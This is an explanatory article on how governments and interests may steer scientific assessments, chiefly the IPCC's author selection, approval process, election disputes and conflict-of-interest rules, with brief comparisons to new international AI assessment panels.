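# Guarding scientific assessments against political steering: the record of the climate panel and others, and how the AI panels compare

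## What is a scientific assessment body, and where can politics enter its work?

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge what existing research shows about a policy question, without doing new research. Governments commission them when the literature is too large or too disputed for officials to sort out alone, as with climate change, species loss and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988 and which now has 195 member states. Governments often help choose the authors and approve the summary, and since the IPCC's early years observers have accused some governments of using that access to distort the conclusions.

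The US National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) defines an assessment as a collective process in which experts review and synthesize scientific knowledge to give its users the information they need. The committee that wrote it stressed that an assessment connects science with decision making but differs from both. While a research paper reports an observation or an experiment, an assessment weighs many papers against each other and judges how strong the evidence is and where it conflicts. Policy advice goes further and recommends a course of action. The IPCC avoids doing so, and *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* quotes its description of its work as "policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". IPCC authors can therefore write what a meter of sea-level rise would do to a port and what a sea wall costs, but they leave the decision to build the wall to the city.

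The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because somebody has to decide which damages to count, which ports to discuss and how much doubt to express. Without that room for judgment, an assessment would be of little use, and nobody would have a reason to steer it.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which dates from 2012, closely resembles the IPCC. Its main governing body is a plenary of member states, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026*. *IPBES-12* (2026), a page from the British nature conservation body JNCC, reports 150 member governments and 13 assessments.

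The two international AI assessments are newer. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), the panel must synthesize existing research in yearly reports on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, free from undue influence by governments, companies or the UN itself. In the International AI Safety Report, experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio assess general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023.

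### From outline to accepted report

The plenary and the Bureau share authority at the IPCC. The plenary is the meeting of all member governments, and it takes the formal decisions. The Bureau is made up of elected scientists, who lead an assessment and select its volunteer authors. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), each body has the final say at a different stage. The timeline of the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, now in preparation, is an example.

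Governments are involved in a report from the start. The Bureau chooses experts for a scoping meeting from names put forward by governments, observer organizations and Bureau members, and the meeting drafts an outline: a list of chapter titles with a few bullet points under each. The plenary then decides whether to produce the report and sets its scope, outline, timetable and budget. It agreed the outline of the Cities report in the summer of 2024, which opened author nominations, as the IPCC's chair recalled in Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. *A New Assessment Cycle*, a book chapter on how the IPCC begins a round of reports, treats the outline as a central route for government influence because it settles which topics get space before the authors start writing.

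Governments, observer organizations and the Bureau may nominate authors. The Bureau of the relevant working group then selects them under the plenary's general guidance (the IPCC has three working groups, on physical science, impacts and cutting emissions). That Bureau may also choose experts whom nobody nominated but whose publications it knows. It must aim for a range of scientific views, regional spread, gender balance and a mix of newcomers and veterans, and it reports to the plenary on how far it succeeded. For the Cities report, the timetable in the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* scheduled the selection to finish by 19 December 2024. Governments do not choose the authors at this stage, but they do elect the Bureau, and *A New Assessment Cycle* cites a remark by Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, about Bureau members who came with "political instructions" from home.

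The authors then write the drafts without governments. Coordinating lead authors are responsible for a whole chapter and lead authors for parts of it, while contributing authors supply text, graphs or data. Outside experts review the first draft, which governments receive only for information. Both experts and governments review the second draft, and each government submits a single integrated set of comments. On the timetable for the Cities report, each round ran for eight weeks, the first in late 2025 and the second from May to July 2026. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), ensure that substantive comments get proper consideration and that the text reflects genuine controversies. Authors must consider governments' comments but need not adopt them. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and authors' responses on its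 website once the report is final.

Government review can also lead authors to censor themselves, which no archive will show. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how authors and Bureau members use the comments to find out which statements will cross a government's "red line" in the plenary. Some then decide to fight for the statement, and others censor themselves. If an author never writes a sentence because they fear the plenary's reaction, there is no earlier text to compare with the published report.

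The summary for policymakers is the short text that governments get and the part most people read. The scientists who co-chair the working group are responsible for drafting it. Governments comment on the draft in writing, then settle it line by line in a plenary with authors present. For the Cities report, the written comment period runs from December 2026 to February 2027, and the plenary is scheduled for 15–19 March 2027, in Singapore according to cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

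Governments "approve" the summary, which means that they have discussed and agreed the text line by line. They "accept" the full chapters, which means that they endorse them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject without having negotiated the wording. The cover of an accepted report must carry the notice that the working group has accepted it "but not approved in detail". An IPCC factsheet adds an intermediate term, "adoption", for the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which brings together the findings of an assessment cycle. Governments go through that text section by section. IPBES also uses approval and acceptance, and its secretariat's note *Matters relating to UNFCCC and other international organizations* (2026) records that its plenary approved a summary and accepted the chapters behind it.

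This distinction determines where a government's objection can change a sentence. An objection can change the summary, provided the new wording stays consistent with the chapters, and the rules call for consulting the coordinating lead authors about that consistency. Under the principles of the IPCC (2013), governments are supposed to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus, so even one unhappy delegation has some leverage. The lead authors keep responsibility for the content of the chapters. After acceptance, however, the authors may still alter a chapter where consistency with the summary requires it, so a compromise between delegates over the summary can, in principle, lead to changes in the underlying science. The authors have to list such changes in writing.

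### Why governments approve anything at all

Having governments agree the final text makes an assessment more complicated than if they only set the question. The argument for it is that a government finds it hard to disown a text it has agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the governments present had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck reports a general expectation that nobody can then reopen the approved statements in the UN climate negotiations. Reuters, in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), likewise attributes the reports' weight to their hundreds of expert authors and the approval of every member state, and notes that international courts have cited them.

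Governments' ownership of the reports they approve has limits. De Pryck gives the example of the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States joined in approving the summary, then had a statement put in the meeting's record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. Later, at that year's UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. A scholar of the IPCC, writing in The Conversation in 2024, explained that the four governments worried their approval would be taken as official support for the 1.5°C goal. Approval therefore seems to bind governments to some degree, since they would not go to that trouble if it had no consequences. Still, this is a single episode, and it shows that a government can distance itself from a report it approved if it accepts some diplomatic embarrassment.

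### What counts as steering

Political steering means changing who writes an assessment, what it covers or what it says to serve an interest rather than to reflect the evidence. Most of what governments do in the process is not steering. A delegate who asks what a sentence means, or points out that a chapter on drought has left out Central Asia, improves the report. De Pryck, who observed plenaries between 2014 and 2022, concludes that most government comments make the summary clearer and that some give a useful "reality check" to abstract statements. De Pryck also finds that other comments are political and come when a country's interests are at stake. For example, De Pryck attributes resistance to terms such as "fossil fuel" at the outline stage partly to oil-producing countries that wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

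The definition is hard to apply because it depends on motive, which delegates seldom state. A careful reader and someone who wants the finding to sound weak may request the same caveat. An outsider can check whether the chapters support the new wording and whether the country that asked for it stood to gain, but neither check is conclusive. Governments often know most about the matters in which they have a stake, so a self-interested comment can also be correct.

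The National Research Council drew a more practical line, between helping to set the questions and controlling the conclusions. It was considering the US Climate Change Science Program, whose assessments needed approval from high-level officials, so the people who used the reports might also control their conclusions. The program posted the versions from before and after government review so that anyone could compare them, but doubts remained. The council's distinction works well for a finished text but less well for an outline, because leaving out a question is an effective way to avoid its answer.

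*Politics of Approval* finds that the political struggle is most visible in the final session, but that attempts to shape the text begin much earlier. It traces them from the election of the Bureau through the outline, the nomination of authors and government review.

The current dispute over when the IPCC should publish its next main reports shows how steering and legitimate participation can look alike. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China have pressed for more time, so that scientists from poorer countries can contribute properly. ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes a letter in which ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island states blame "entrenched interests". Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, has an obvious stake in delay. But the climate scientist who represents Kenya also argues that a very fast process would not be inclusive,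 and Saudi Arabia's interest does not make that argument false. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) describes Zambia's position that the reports could appear on time and still include developing countries, given safeguards such as review periods that do not overlap. On a strict reading, a delay is steering only if it alters the authorship, coverage or findings, though a report is much less useful if it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform.

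### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Scholars commonly judge assessments by three qualities set out in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). Credibility is how far people regard the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is how far they regard the process as unbiased and fair to different interests and points of view. Relevance, which the paper calls salience, is whether the information bears on the choices people face and reaches them in time. All three depend on an audience's judgment, and audiences differ in their judgments. This complicates the study of steering, because an assessment can lose credibility over interference that never took place and keep it when interference goes unnoticed.

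Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment needs a minimum of each quality, and that plenty of one will not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC focused on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries began to ask why so few of its scientists and perspectives came from the developing world.

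Improving one quality can weaken another. If governments help to frame the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders are more likely to suspect that politics has biased the science. Isolating the scientists from governments protects their credibility but makes them more likely to answer questions nobody asked. Some changes improve several qualities together. Bringing developing-country scientists into an assessment that northern scientists dominate can add missing knowledge, prompt better questions and make the process fairer. Consensus rules are a harder case. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) lists the right of veto among its trade-offs because a veto can increase legitimacy and buy-in but also allow vested interests to delay progress.

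The evidence for all this is little more than suggestive. Sarkki and colleagues drew on two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews, all about biodiversity. The original case studies by Cash and colleagues covered water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries, none of which involves nearly 200 governments agreeing a summary line by line. The three qualities are useful for sorting the arguments about government involvement, but they don't show how much an approval session reduces credibility or whether the added ownership is worth that loss.

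Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before writing the Council on Foreign Relations article. He sees the UN AI Panel facing the same dilemma, because too much government involvement can compromise the science and complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. The IPCC and IPBES address this by giving governments, elected leaders and experts separate roles, but this takes time. By Oweke's figures, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES assessment about three, which leaves room for extensive review, whereas the UN AI Panel has to produce a report every year.

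## How are authors chosen, and who has been accused of steering the choice?

An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years, which leaves time for a wide search for authors. For the Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation, the secretariat called for nominations on 7 March 2025, according to a letter from the IPCC (2025). The call drew 3,771 nominees. By 18 August the Bureau had chosen 664 experts from 111 countries as coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors, the IPCC (2025) announced. With roughly six nominees for every place, a government that nominates an expert can't count on that expert being chosen. Governments have more influence over who chooses the authors, because they elect the Bureau, and the two best-documented accusations of steering concern those elections.

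### From nomination to author list

Each government nominates authors through its focal point, the official or office that deals with the IPCC. *Contributing to the IPCC*, the British government's guidance, explains that British experts apply to their focal point, which nominates those who meet its criteria. For the Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013 and 2014, 154 people applied in Britain. A small panel reviewed the applications and put all of them forward, and the IPCC selected 63. These figures come from *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, which draws on interviews with IPCC participants and is a chapter in the same book as *A New Assessment Cycle*.

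A government that forwards every applicant is hardly steering the choice, but many governments forward no one. In an IPCC survey, half of the focal points from developing countries and from economies in transition (mostly former communist states) said they had nominated no one for the Fourth Assessment Report, while more than 90% of those from developed countries had submitted names. Only 38 of the 194 member countries answered. According to the chapter, the true nomination rate was probably even lower, since countries that reply to surveys are probably more engaged.

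Some scientists from developing countries also told the InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC in 2010, that their governments' focal points sometimes nominated unsuitable people. They said that either the officials did not know who the right scientists were or "political considerations are given more weight than scientific qualifications". The second explanation is a plausible accusation of steering, but the chapter does not identify a country or case.

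Once nominations close, the list goes to the working group's technical support unit, a staff of five to fifteen that runs the report day to day. The unit first gauges each nominee's scientific standing, using citation counts and measures such as the h-index (an h-index of 20 means a researcher has 20 papers cited at least 20 times each). The co-chairs and the rest of the working group's Bureau then weigh that standing against the balance of views, region, gender and experience that the rules require. Under IPCC rules, an author team should have at least one member from a developing country and normally two or more. Where there are too few nominees, Bureau members and staff look for more.

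The shortlist then goes to the full Bureau, which can send it back. It did so during the Fifth Assessment, asking the working group on physical science to reconsider the geographical balance of its authors. People who had compiled such lists complained in interviews that they could not achieve this balance when so many developing-country focal points had nominated nobody.

The co-chairs matter most in choosing authors. Under the IPCC's terms of reference (2018), the other members of a working group's Bureau advise them on the choice. Each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the developed country's government pays for the technical support unit and hosts it. The IPCC's table of candidates for the 2008 elections (IPCC, 2008) lists offers from the United States and Switzerland to host units alongside their nominations for co-chair. *A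 New Assessment Cycle* describes the developed-country co-chair as the most influential person on a working group's Bureau, with the closest contact with the emerging report and the staff to carry out a vision for it. Governments that want a say over authorship therefore have good reason to campaign for the co-chair posts.

### Robert Watson and the ExxonMobil memo

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had served in the Clinton administration, chaired the IPCC when George W. Bush became president in January 2001. On 6 February, Randy Randol, a lobbyist for ExxonMobil, faxed a memo to the White House's environmental office. The online archive Climate Files summarizes it in *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*. Randol asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" He also asked whether three officials he regarded as "Clinton/Gore carry-overs" had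 lost their positions. He recommended Richard Lindzen and John Christy, two scientists known for disputing mainstream views of climate change, for posts managing US participation in the IPCC, and he argued for delaying the assessment then under way.

In April 2002 the administration declined to renominate Watson. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, released the memo that week. NRDC's *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002) accused ExxonMobil and other energy companies of a "behind-the-scenes effort" to disrupt the IPCC. A later NRDC statement, *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist*, added that the decision had come immediately after closed-door talks with oil, utility and car industry lobbyists.

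White House officials told The New York Times that Randol's letter had "no bearing on decisions about the panel". Randol did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. The government was nonetheless fairly open about wanting a new chair. Mail & Guardian's *Don’t like the message?* (2002) quoted an unnamed official as saying, "The administration is unhappy with Watson," and noted that Watson had criticized Bush's response to global warming.

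On 19 April, Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist, beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) reported as fact that the administration had acted on the fossil fuel industry's advice. The delegates it spoke to gave other reasons for the American vote. They said supporting Pachauri helped relations with India and let Washington say it was backing developing countries. The most important reason, they said, was that the IPCC would carry less weight in American politics without an American chair.

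The memo shows that ExxonMobil asked for Watson's removal, and the administration withdrew its support for him fourteen months later. The request may have influenced that decision, but the administration had its own quarrel with Watson and might have dropped him anyway. The third motive the delegates described is political whether or not ExxonMobil was involved.

The United States also had only one vote, and Watson lost by 27. Nearly all the other industrialized countries backed him, while Japan and the developing countries wanted new leadership. India had nominated Pachauri the previous September and, according to Lewis (2002), was the only country to nominate a candidate by the March deadline. The American decision deprived Watson of his own government's nomination and may have changed other votes, but it doesn't by itself explain the result.

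A change of chair also doesn't lead directly to a change of authors, because the working groups' Bureaus select them. John Houghton, a British scientist who had just stepped down as a working group co-chair, had expected the United States to support Watson, but he called Pachauri "an able person of high integrity". The case is good evidence that a government withdrew its support from an IPCC leader for political reasons, but it is not evidence that the next assessment had worse authors.

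### The Iranian candidate

The next elections, in September 2008, are better documented. The United States had nominated Christopher Field, a Stanford professor, as developed-country co-chair of the working group on impacts, and nobody opposed him. Iran had nominated Mostafa Jafari as the developing-country co-chair. The US State Department told embassies in a confidential cable of 2 September, *Lifelines for IPCC Working Group Election* (2008), that the American delegation was "working actively to prevent the election of an Iranian scientist". WikiLeaks later published the cable.

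The department's objections to Jafari were diplomatic and practical, not scientific. It called him "highly-qualified" and noted his research ties to Britain and Japan, though it also described him as a senior government employee who had represented Iran in international negotiations. Co-chairs work closely together for at least four years and often travel to or live in each other's countries. The department argued that joint American and Iranian leadership could conflict with US policy toward Iran and would complicate the American commitment to pay for the support unit. It also argued that withdrawing Field would give Iran an effective veto over later American nominees, and that an American co-chair "significantly bolsters U.S. interests on climate change".

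The cable also records that US officials lobbied before the meeting. They contacted the Austrian delegate who represented the European Union on the nominating committee, along with the delegations of Mali, Argentina, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. They also approached Pachauri, who, by their account, "agreed to work on this issue". Pachauri's spokesman later denied this, telling The Guardian, in remarks that VOA reported, that Pachauri "neither influenced, nor agreed to influence, the election", and that doing so was outside his mandate and impossible for him. The cable is the Americans' own record of what Pachauri told them, so it doesn't establish whether they understood him correctly or whether he did anything afterward.

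Field took office alongside Vicente Barros of Argentina. *A New Assessment Cycle* concludes that the US campaign was effective, and reports that the US delegation had promised the governments it approached that it would consider their preferences in the elections. Yulia Yamineva, a researcher who observed the process, found that many delegations had arrived with guidance from their foreign ministries on whom to support, so the US case was probably unusual mainly because its cables were leaked.

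This case fits the definition of steering more closely than the Watson affair does. For reasons unrelated to evidence, a government set out to change who would lead the selection of authors, and it recorded those reasons itself. It is harder to identify any damage, since Barros was a climatologist with more than a hundred papers, and the same elections gave another Iranian, Fatemeh Rahimzadeh, a vice-chair's post elsewhere on the Bureau. Nothing in the cable concerns particular authors or findings.

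### The American withdrawal

The United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, left the panel altogether in January 2026, according to Reuters (2026). By then the Bureau had chosen the Seventh Assessment's authors. In *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, the climate news site Carbon Brief counted 55 from the United States. Only Britain had more, with 59.

Under the rules, American academics don't need a nomination from the US government. Bureau members can also nominate authors, and so can accredited observer organizations, according to IAP's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*. Scientists from developing countries whose governments nominated nobody have long obtained nominations through an international organization or another country's focal point. The IPCC's announcement does not break down the 664 experts by nominator, so it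 doesn't show how many of the 55 Americans were nominated by each route.

A country that leaves the IPCC loses its say over the Bureau, the outline and the summary, so leaving is a poor way to steer an assessment. Withdrawal may still affect who can take part, because it can reduce funding. The IPCC expects developed countries to cover the travel of the experts they nominate, and it pays for authors from developing and transition countries from a trust fund that relies on voluntary contributions. If other governments don't replace the largest contributor's money, authors from poorer countries could be the first to miss meetings.

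### Authors from richer countries

For decades, developing countries have made a different complaint, that researchers and institutions from rich countries dominate the author teams. The physical science report in the first assessment, published in 1990, had 35 authors from 12 countries. Brazil, China and India each supplied one lead author, and other developing countries supplied none. The balance has since changed a good deal. The table uses the IPCC's figures for its last two main assessments and its announcement of the Cities report authors. The number of nominations for the Sixth Assessment comes from *The Order of Scientific Assessment*.

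| Report | Nominations | Experts selected | From developing or transition countries | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Assessment | 2,858 | 721 | 44% | 33% |
| Seventh Assessment | 3,771 | 664 | 51% | 46% |
| Climate Change and Cities | 1,201 | 97 | 54.6% | 53% |

The IPCC's regional category slightly overstates developing countries' share of authors, because it also includes economies in transition. Carbon Brief sorted the Seventh Assessment's authors by citizenship and found an even split between the global north and south. The south's share is still far below its share of the world's population, but it is much nearer parity than when an IPCC scholar writing in The Conversation in 2024 called developing countries "dramatically underrepresented".

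Appointing equal numbers of authors from rich and poor countries may not give them equal influence. Lead authors recruit contributing authors, often their own colleagues, and the rules on regional balance do not cover these recruits. Industrialized countries supplied 90% of contributing authors over the first four assessments. Scientists from poorer countries also do badly on the measures of expertise that the support units use. A 2003 study of one major journal index found that 66% of its science journals and 85% of its social science journals came from English-speaking countries. Other research has found that papers by scientists outside the United States and Europe attract fewer citations. Some working groups adjust their measures of expertise to regional conditions.

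Funding influences the research literature as well as the choice of authors. Funders, mainly the United States, Britain and the European Union, spent an estimated $620 million on climate research about Africa between 1990 and 2020, largely according to their own priorities. An African lead author may therefore be assessing research on Africa that foreign governments chose to commission.

The same divide can appear within author teams. Some IPCC participants told the chapter's author that only half of a team contributed meaningfully, then paused as if to add "and you know which half". O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck's team attended twelve lead author meetings and conducted more than 200 interviews during the Sixth Assessment. In *Inside the IPCC* (2024), they similarly found that authors' experiences were tied to the inequities between north and south that mark many international negotiations.

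India's representative at the IPCC, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, argues that the imbalance affects the reports' content. He told Reuters that the reports sometimes "simply ducked" questions of equity. For example, he says the models the IPCC uses to project warming under different emissions scenarios neglect rich countries' historical emissions and poor countries' need to develop. India has an interest in this argument because its government wants the countries that grew rich on fossil fuels to make the largest cuts, but his claim is specific enough to check against the models.

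Some insiders think the push for regional balance has gone too far. One told the InterAcademy Council that too much attention to it "spoils academic integrity, in some cases". That is right only if the Bureau passes over better-qualified people for the sake of region. The usual way to show this is to compare citation records, but that measure is itself in dispute. A chapter on African agriculture, for example, may need knowledge that citation counts don't capture.

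The imbalance is probably more serious than either election case because it has affected every assessment. It is not steering, however, because it can arise without anyone intending it. A Bureau that sincerely looked for the most-cited people in each field would still produce it.

### Who writes the scenarios?

In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. looks for concentrated influence at an earlier stage, among the researchers who design the emissions scenarios for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). In this international project, climate modelers run the same scenarios so that they can compare results. The IPCC does not run CMIP, which belongs to the World Climate Research Programme, but every IPCC assessment relies on its projections, as do national assessments and financial stress tests.

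Pielke estimates that about two hundred people in some fifteen institutions develop these scenarios. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany stand out. For the newest set, he counted 64 people who wrote the paper describing the design or created the accompanying dataset. Of these, 21 had co-authored at least one of the 13 papers behind earlier generations of scenarios. Five, including two of the three current co-chairs, had worked on all three earlier frameworks. Sixteen of the dataset's 29 creators were affiliated with IIASA or Potsdam.

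Pielke also objects to the funding. ClimateWorks and Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaign for faster emissions cuts, have paid for scenarios that central banks use, and some of the lead modelers on that work are also lead authors on the CMIP scenarios. Pielke says explicitly that he alleges no wrongdoing, but he complains that institutions with this much influence have no clear rules on who takes part, who chooses them and who they answer to.

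This is persuasive as a point about governance. The IPCC's rules on nomination and balance apply to the people who assess the literature, but a body outside the IPCC produces the scenarios that the literature on future warming largely depends on. Even a perfectly balanced author team would be assessing work based on those scenarios.

The numbers are weaker evidence that the group selects itself or that its membership biases the results. Two-thirds of the 64 had not worked on any of the foundational papers, and the same names will inevitably recur in a technical specialty with about two hundred practitioners. Pielke believes that the group kept an implausibly extreme scenario, RCP8.5, in use for too long, but by his own account the same community retired it in the latest round. A stronger test would be to have modelers outside the main institutions build scenarios from the same evidence and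 see how far the results diverged.

Pielke and Jayaraman both object that a few institutions decide which possible futures everyone else studies. Pielke worries about advocates of rapid emissions cuts, while Jayaraman worries about the interests of rich countries.

### Do the safeguards on selection work?

The oldest safeguard is to let governments nominate authors but have the Bureau choose them. The Bureau has a real choice, since it turns down most nominees, and in Britain's case the government had not narrowed the field beforehand. This works best against a government that wants to insert a particular author. It works less well when a government nominates nobody or holds back an expert, because the Bureau can look outside the lists but has to know whom to look for. The safeguard also depends on the Bureau being independent, and in 2008 the lobbying took place at the level of the Bureau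 itself.

The IPCC's rules do not limit the share of authors who come from government lists. A limit would reserve places for experts whom no government put forward, which could matter where officials filter names for political reasons. But it would be crude, because it would also count the British experts who went through their focal point, even though their government forwarded everyone who applied.

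The second safeguard is published criteria. In its review, the InterAcademy Council recommended changes to the criteria and process for selecting authors, and the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures in response. Women made up 8% of authors in the first assessment and 46% in the seventh, and the share from developing and transition countries has also risen. The criteria probably contributed, since the full Bureau has sent a list back on grounds of regional balance. It also helped that more women and more scientists from poorer countries entered climate research over the same decades, and that the UN was setting its own targets for gender balance.

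These gains are in qualities that anyone can count. The rules also call for a range of scientific views, which may matter more for the findings, but the IPCC's announcements include no comparable figures on views. An outsider can see that a chapter has two authors from Africa but not whether the Bureau left out a respected dissenter. After hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in 2009, critics accused a few long-standing IPCC members of excluding dissenting research. The IPCC responded by putting more weight on mixing newcomers with veterans. More than half of the Sixth Assessment's authors were new to the IPCC, which makes it harder for the same small group to stay in control, but newcomers may hold the same views as the people they replace.

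The rules for electing the Bureau have had the clearest test, and they did not work well. The IPCC adopted them in April 2006 and has amended them three times since; the latest version is IPCC (2022). They set out how a nominations committee presents candidates and how regional groups try to agree on them before any vote. The State Department campaigned against Jafari two years after the rules came into force, and its officials lobbied the nominations committee too.

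## Do conflict-of-interest rules keep interested authors from shaping a report?

The IPCC adopted its first organization-wide conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, 23 years after its founding and only after a crisis. Hackers released the East Anglia emails in November 2009. Two months later, the IPCC conceded that its 2007 report had wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Entrevue's *GIEC : des salariés du pétrole parmi les auteurs, une transparence encore insuffisante* traces the 2011 policy to the council's recommendations.

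The emails raised questions about the treatment of dissent, and the glacier claim got through because of poor checking. Neither scandal was about an author with money at stake, but both reduced public trust in the IPCC, which the policy was meant to restore. The IPCC (2011) gave the policy's purpose as protecting the "legitimacy, integrity, trust, and credibility" of the organization and the people who prepare its reports. By that standard, the policy fails if an author's conflict of interest alone gives a reasonable person cause to dismiss a report, even when every finding is sound.

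### What the policy requires

The current text dates from August 2024. It covers the Bureau, everyone who leads a chapter or is responsible for part of one, the review editors and the support units' professional staff. It does not cover contributing authors or the experts and officials who comment on drafts.

The policy defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give any person or organization an unfair advantage. It treats bias, meaning a strongly held point of view, separately, and the IPCC deals with it by putting people with different views on the same team. An economist who has argued for carbon taxes all her career has a bias, but she would have a conflict of interest if she also owned a firm that trades carbon credits.

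The distinction is sensible, but the policy's wording doesn't settle the hardest cases. Under the main definition, an interest is a conflict if it could impair objectivity, and a salary from an oil company surely could. The policy's next paragraph describes a conflict more narrowly, as a case where someone "could secure a direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. An oil company's employee may gain nothing directly from a favorable passage on carbon capture, because the benefit goes to the company. A Bureau could therefore find that the same employee has a conflict under the first wording but not under the second. The guidance for the disclosure form joins the two tests with an "and", which favors the narrower reading, though people must also disclose anything that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity.

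The disclosure rules are fairly thorough. Authors must report any pay from an organization with an interest in the subject, along with research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony and seats on the boards of advocacy groups. They also state who pays for their IPCC travel. They can leave out broad mutual funds, past interests that can no longer affect their behavior, and future interests that are merely possible, such as a job at an oil company that they might apply for one day. Once they have applied, the job counts as a current interest. They update the information once a year.

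The person's role determines who evaluates the form:

| Role | Who evaluates the form | If the conflict can't be resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate for the Bureau | Conflict-of-interest committee | The candidate can't stand for election |
| Sitting Bureau member | Conflict-of-interest committee | The committee decides what to do |
| Author or review editor | Bureau of the working group | The person can't take part, though the committee can make an exception for an author |
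| Support unit staff | Bureau of the working group | The person can't take part |

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee consists of the elected members of the Executive Committee, who include the working group co-chairs, and two legal experts from the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization. It considers an author's case only if the working group's Bureau refers it or the author asks for a review. The Bureau can usually decide whether to refer a case, but it is supposed to do so if it can't resolve an author's conflict and wants to keep the author for a unique contribution. The committee may let the author stay if the IPCC can keep the conflict from harming the report, but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons. Otherwise the disclosure forms and deliberations stay confidential, and the secretariat destroys the records five years after the assessment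 cycle ends.

People can resolve a conflict by giving up the interest, for example by selling shares, or by staying out of the discussions and decisions it affects (recusal).

### Saudi Aramco's employees

Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese economist, has worked for the Saudi state oil company Saudi Aramco for about twenty years and has taken part in the IPCC for about as long. The Saudi government nominated him for the Seventh Assessment. Mathiesen (2025), in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*, reported that opponents denounced the proposal to give him a leading role as "political capture", while a Saudi spokesperson said the country wanted the IPCC's work to "reflect rigorous science". In August 2025 the IPCC named him a coordinating lead author all the same, as Mathiesen (2025), in *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*, also reported. His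 chapter covers the analysis of public policies, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Le pétrole saoudien a-t-il infiltré les rangs du GIEC ?*

The co-chairs proposed Babiker over dozens of other nominees, including Jan Minx of the Potsdam Institute, who specializes in measuring what climate policies have achieved. At a plenary in February 2025, Saudi diplomats had repeatedly opposed including that kind of analysis. This sequence suggests but doesn't prove that the co-chairs made their choice to please the Saudi government. They said that all their choices had support.

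Babiker has not hidden his employer. In Rzeczpospolita's *Pracownicy giganta naftowego piszą kluczowy raport klimatyczny?*, Julia Steinberger, a professor at the University of Lausanne, recalls meeting him at breakfast when she first worked on an IPCC report. When he told her where he worked, she asked whether that was a conflict of interest. By her account, he answered that he had declared it on the form. Disclosure seems to have worked in his case, and the dispute is over what the IPCC did with the information.

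In September 2026 The Guardian, the broadcasters 3sat and ZDF, the French newspaper L'Humanité and other partners published an investigation of the working group on cutting emissions. Authors' interests matter a great deal in this group because it judges policies and technologies that companies stand to gain or lose from. The Guardian examined the biographies of the group's 223 lead authors and showed its findings to outside experts. It identified 20 cases that raised strong concern about conflicts of interest, 11 of them linked to Saudi Arabia, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. ZDF's account, *Lobby-Skandal beim Weltklimarat?* by Haas and Denker, counted 29 of the 223 (13%) with contacts in the oil and gas industry, and also put the number with ties to the Saudi energy sector at 11.

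The totals of 20 and 29 measure different things. Haas and Denker don't define "contacts", which might mean anything from a salary to a joint paper. The Guardian's total of 20 depends on a judgment of how serious each case was, and not all the cases involve fossil fuels. The nine without a Saudi link include academics with industry sponsorship, but also people with ties to environmental campaigning and sustainable finance, so the investigation did not find 20 oil industry authors. Neither count applies to the IPCC's other two working groups, which deal with different subjects.

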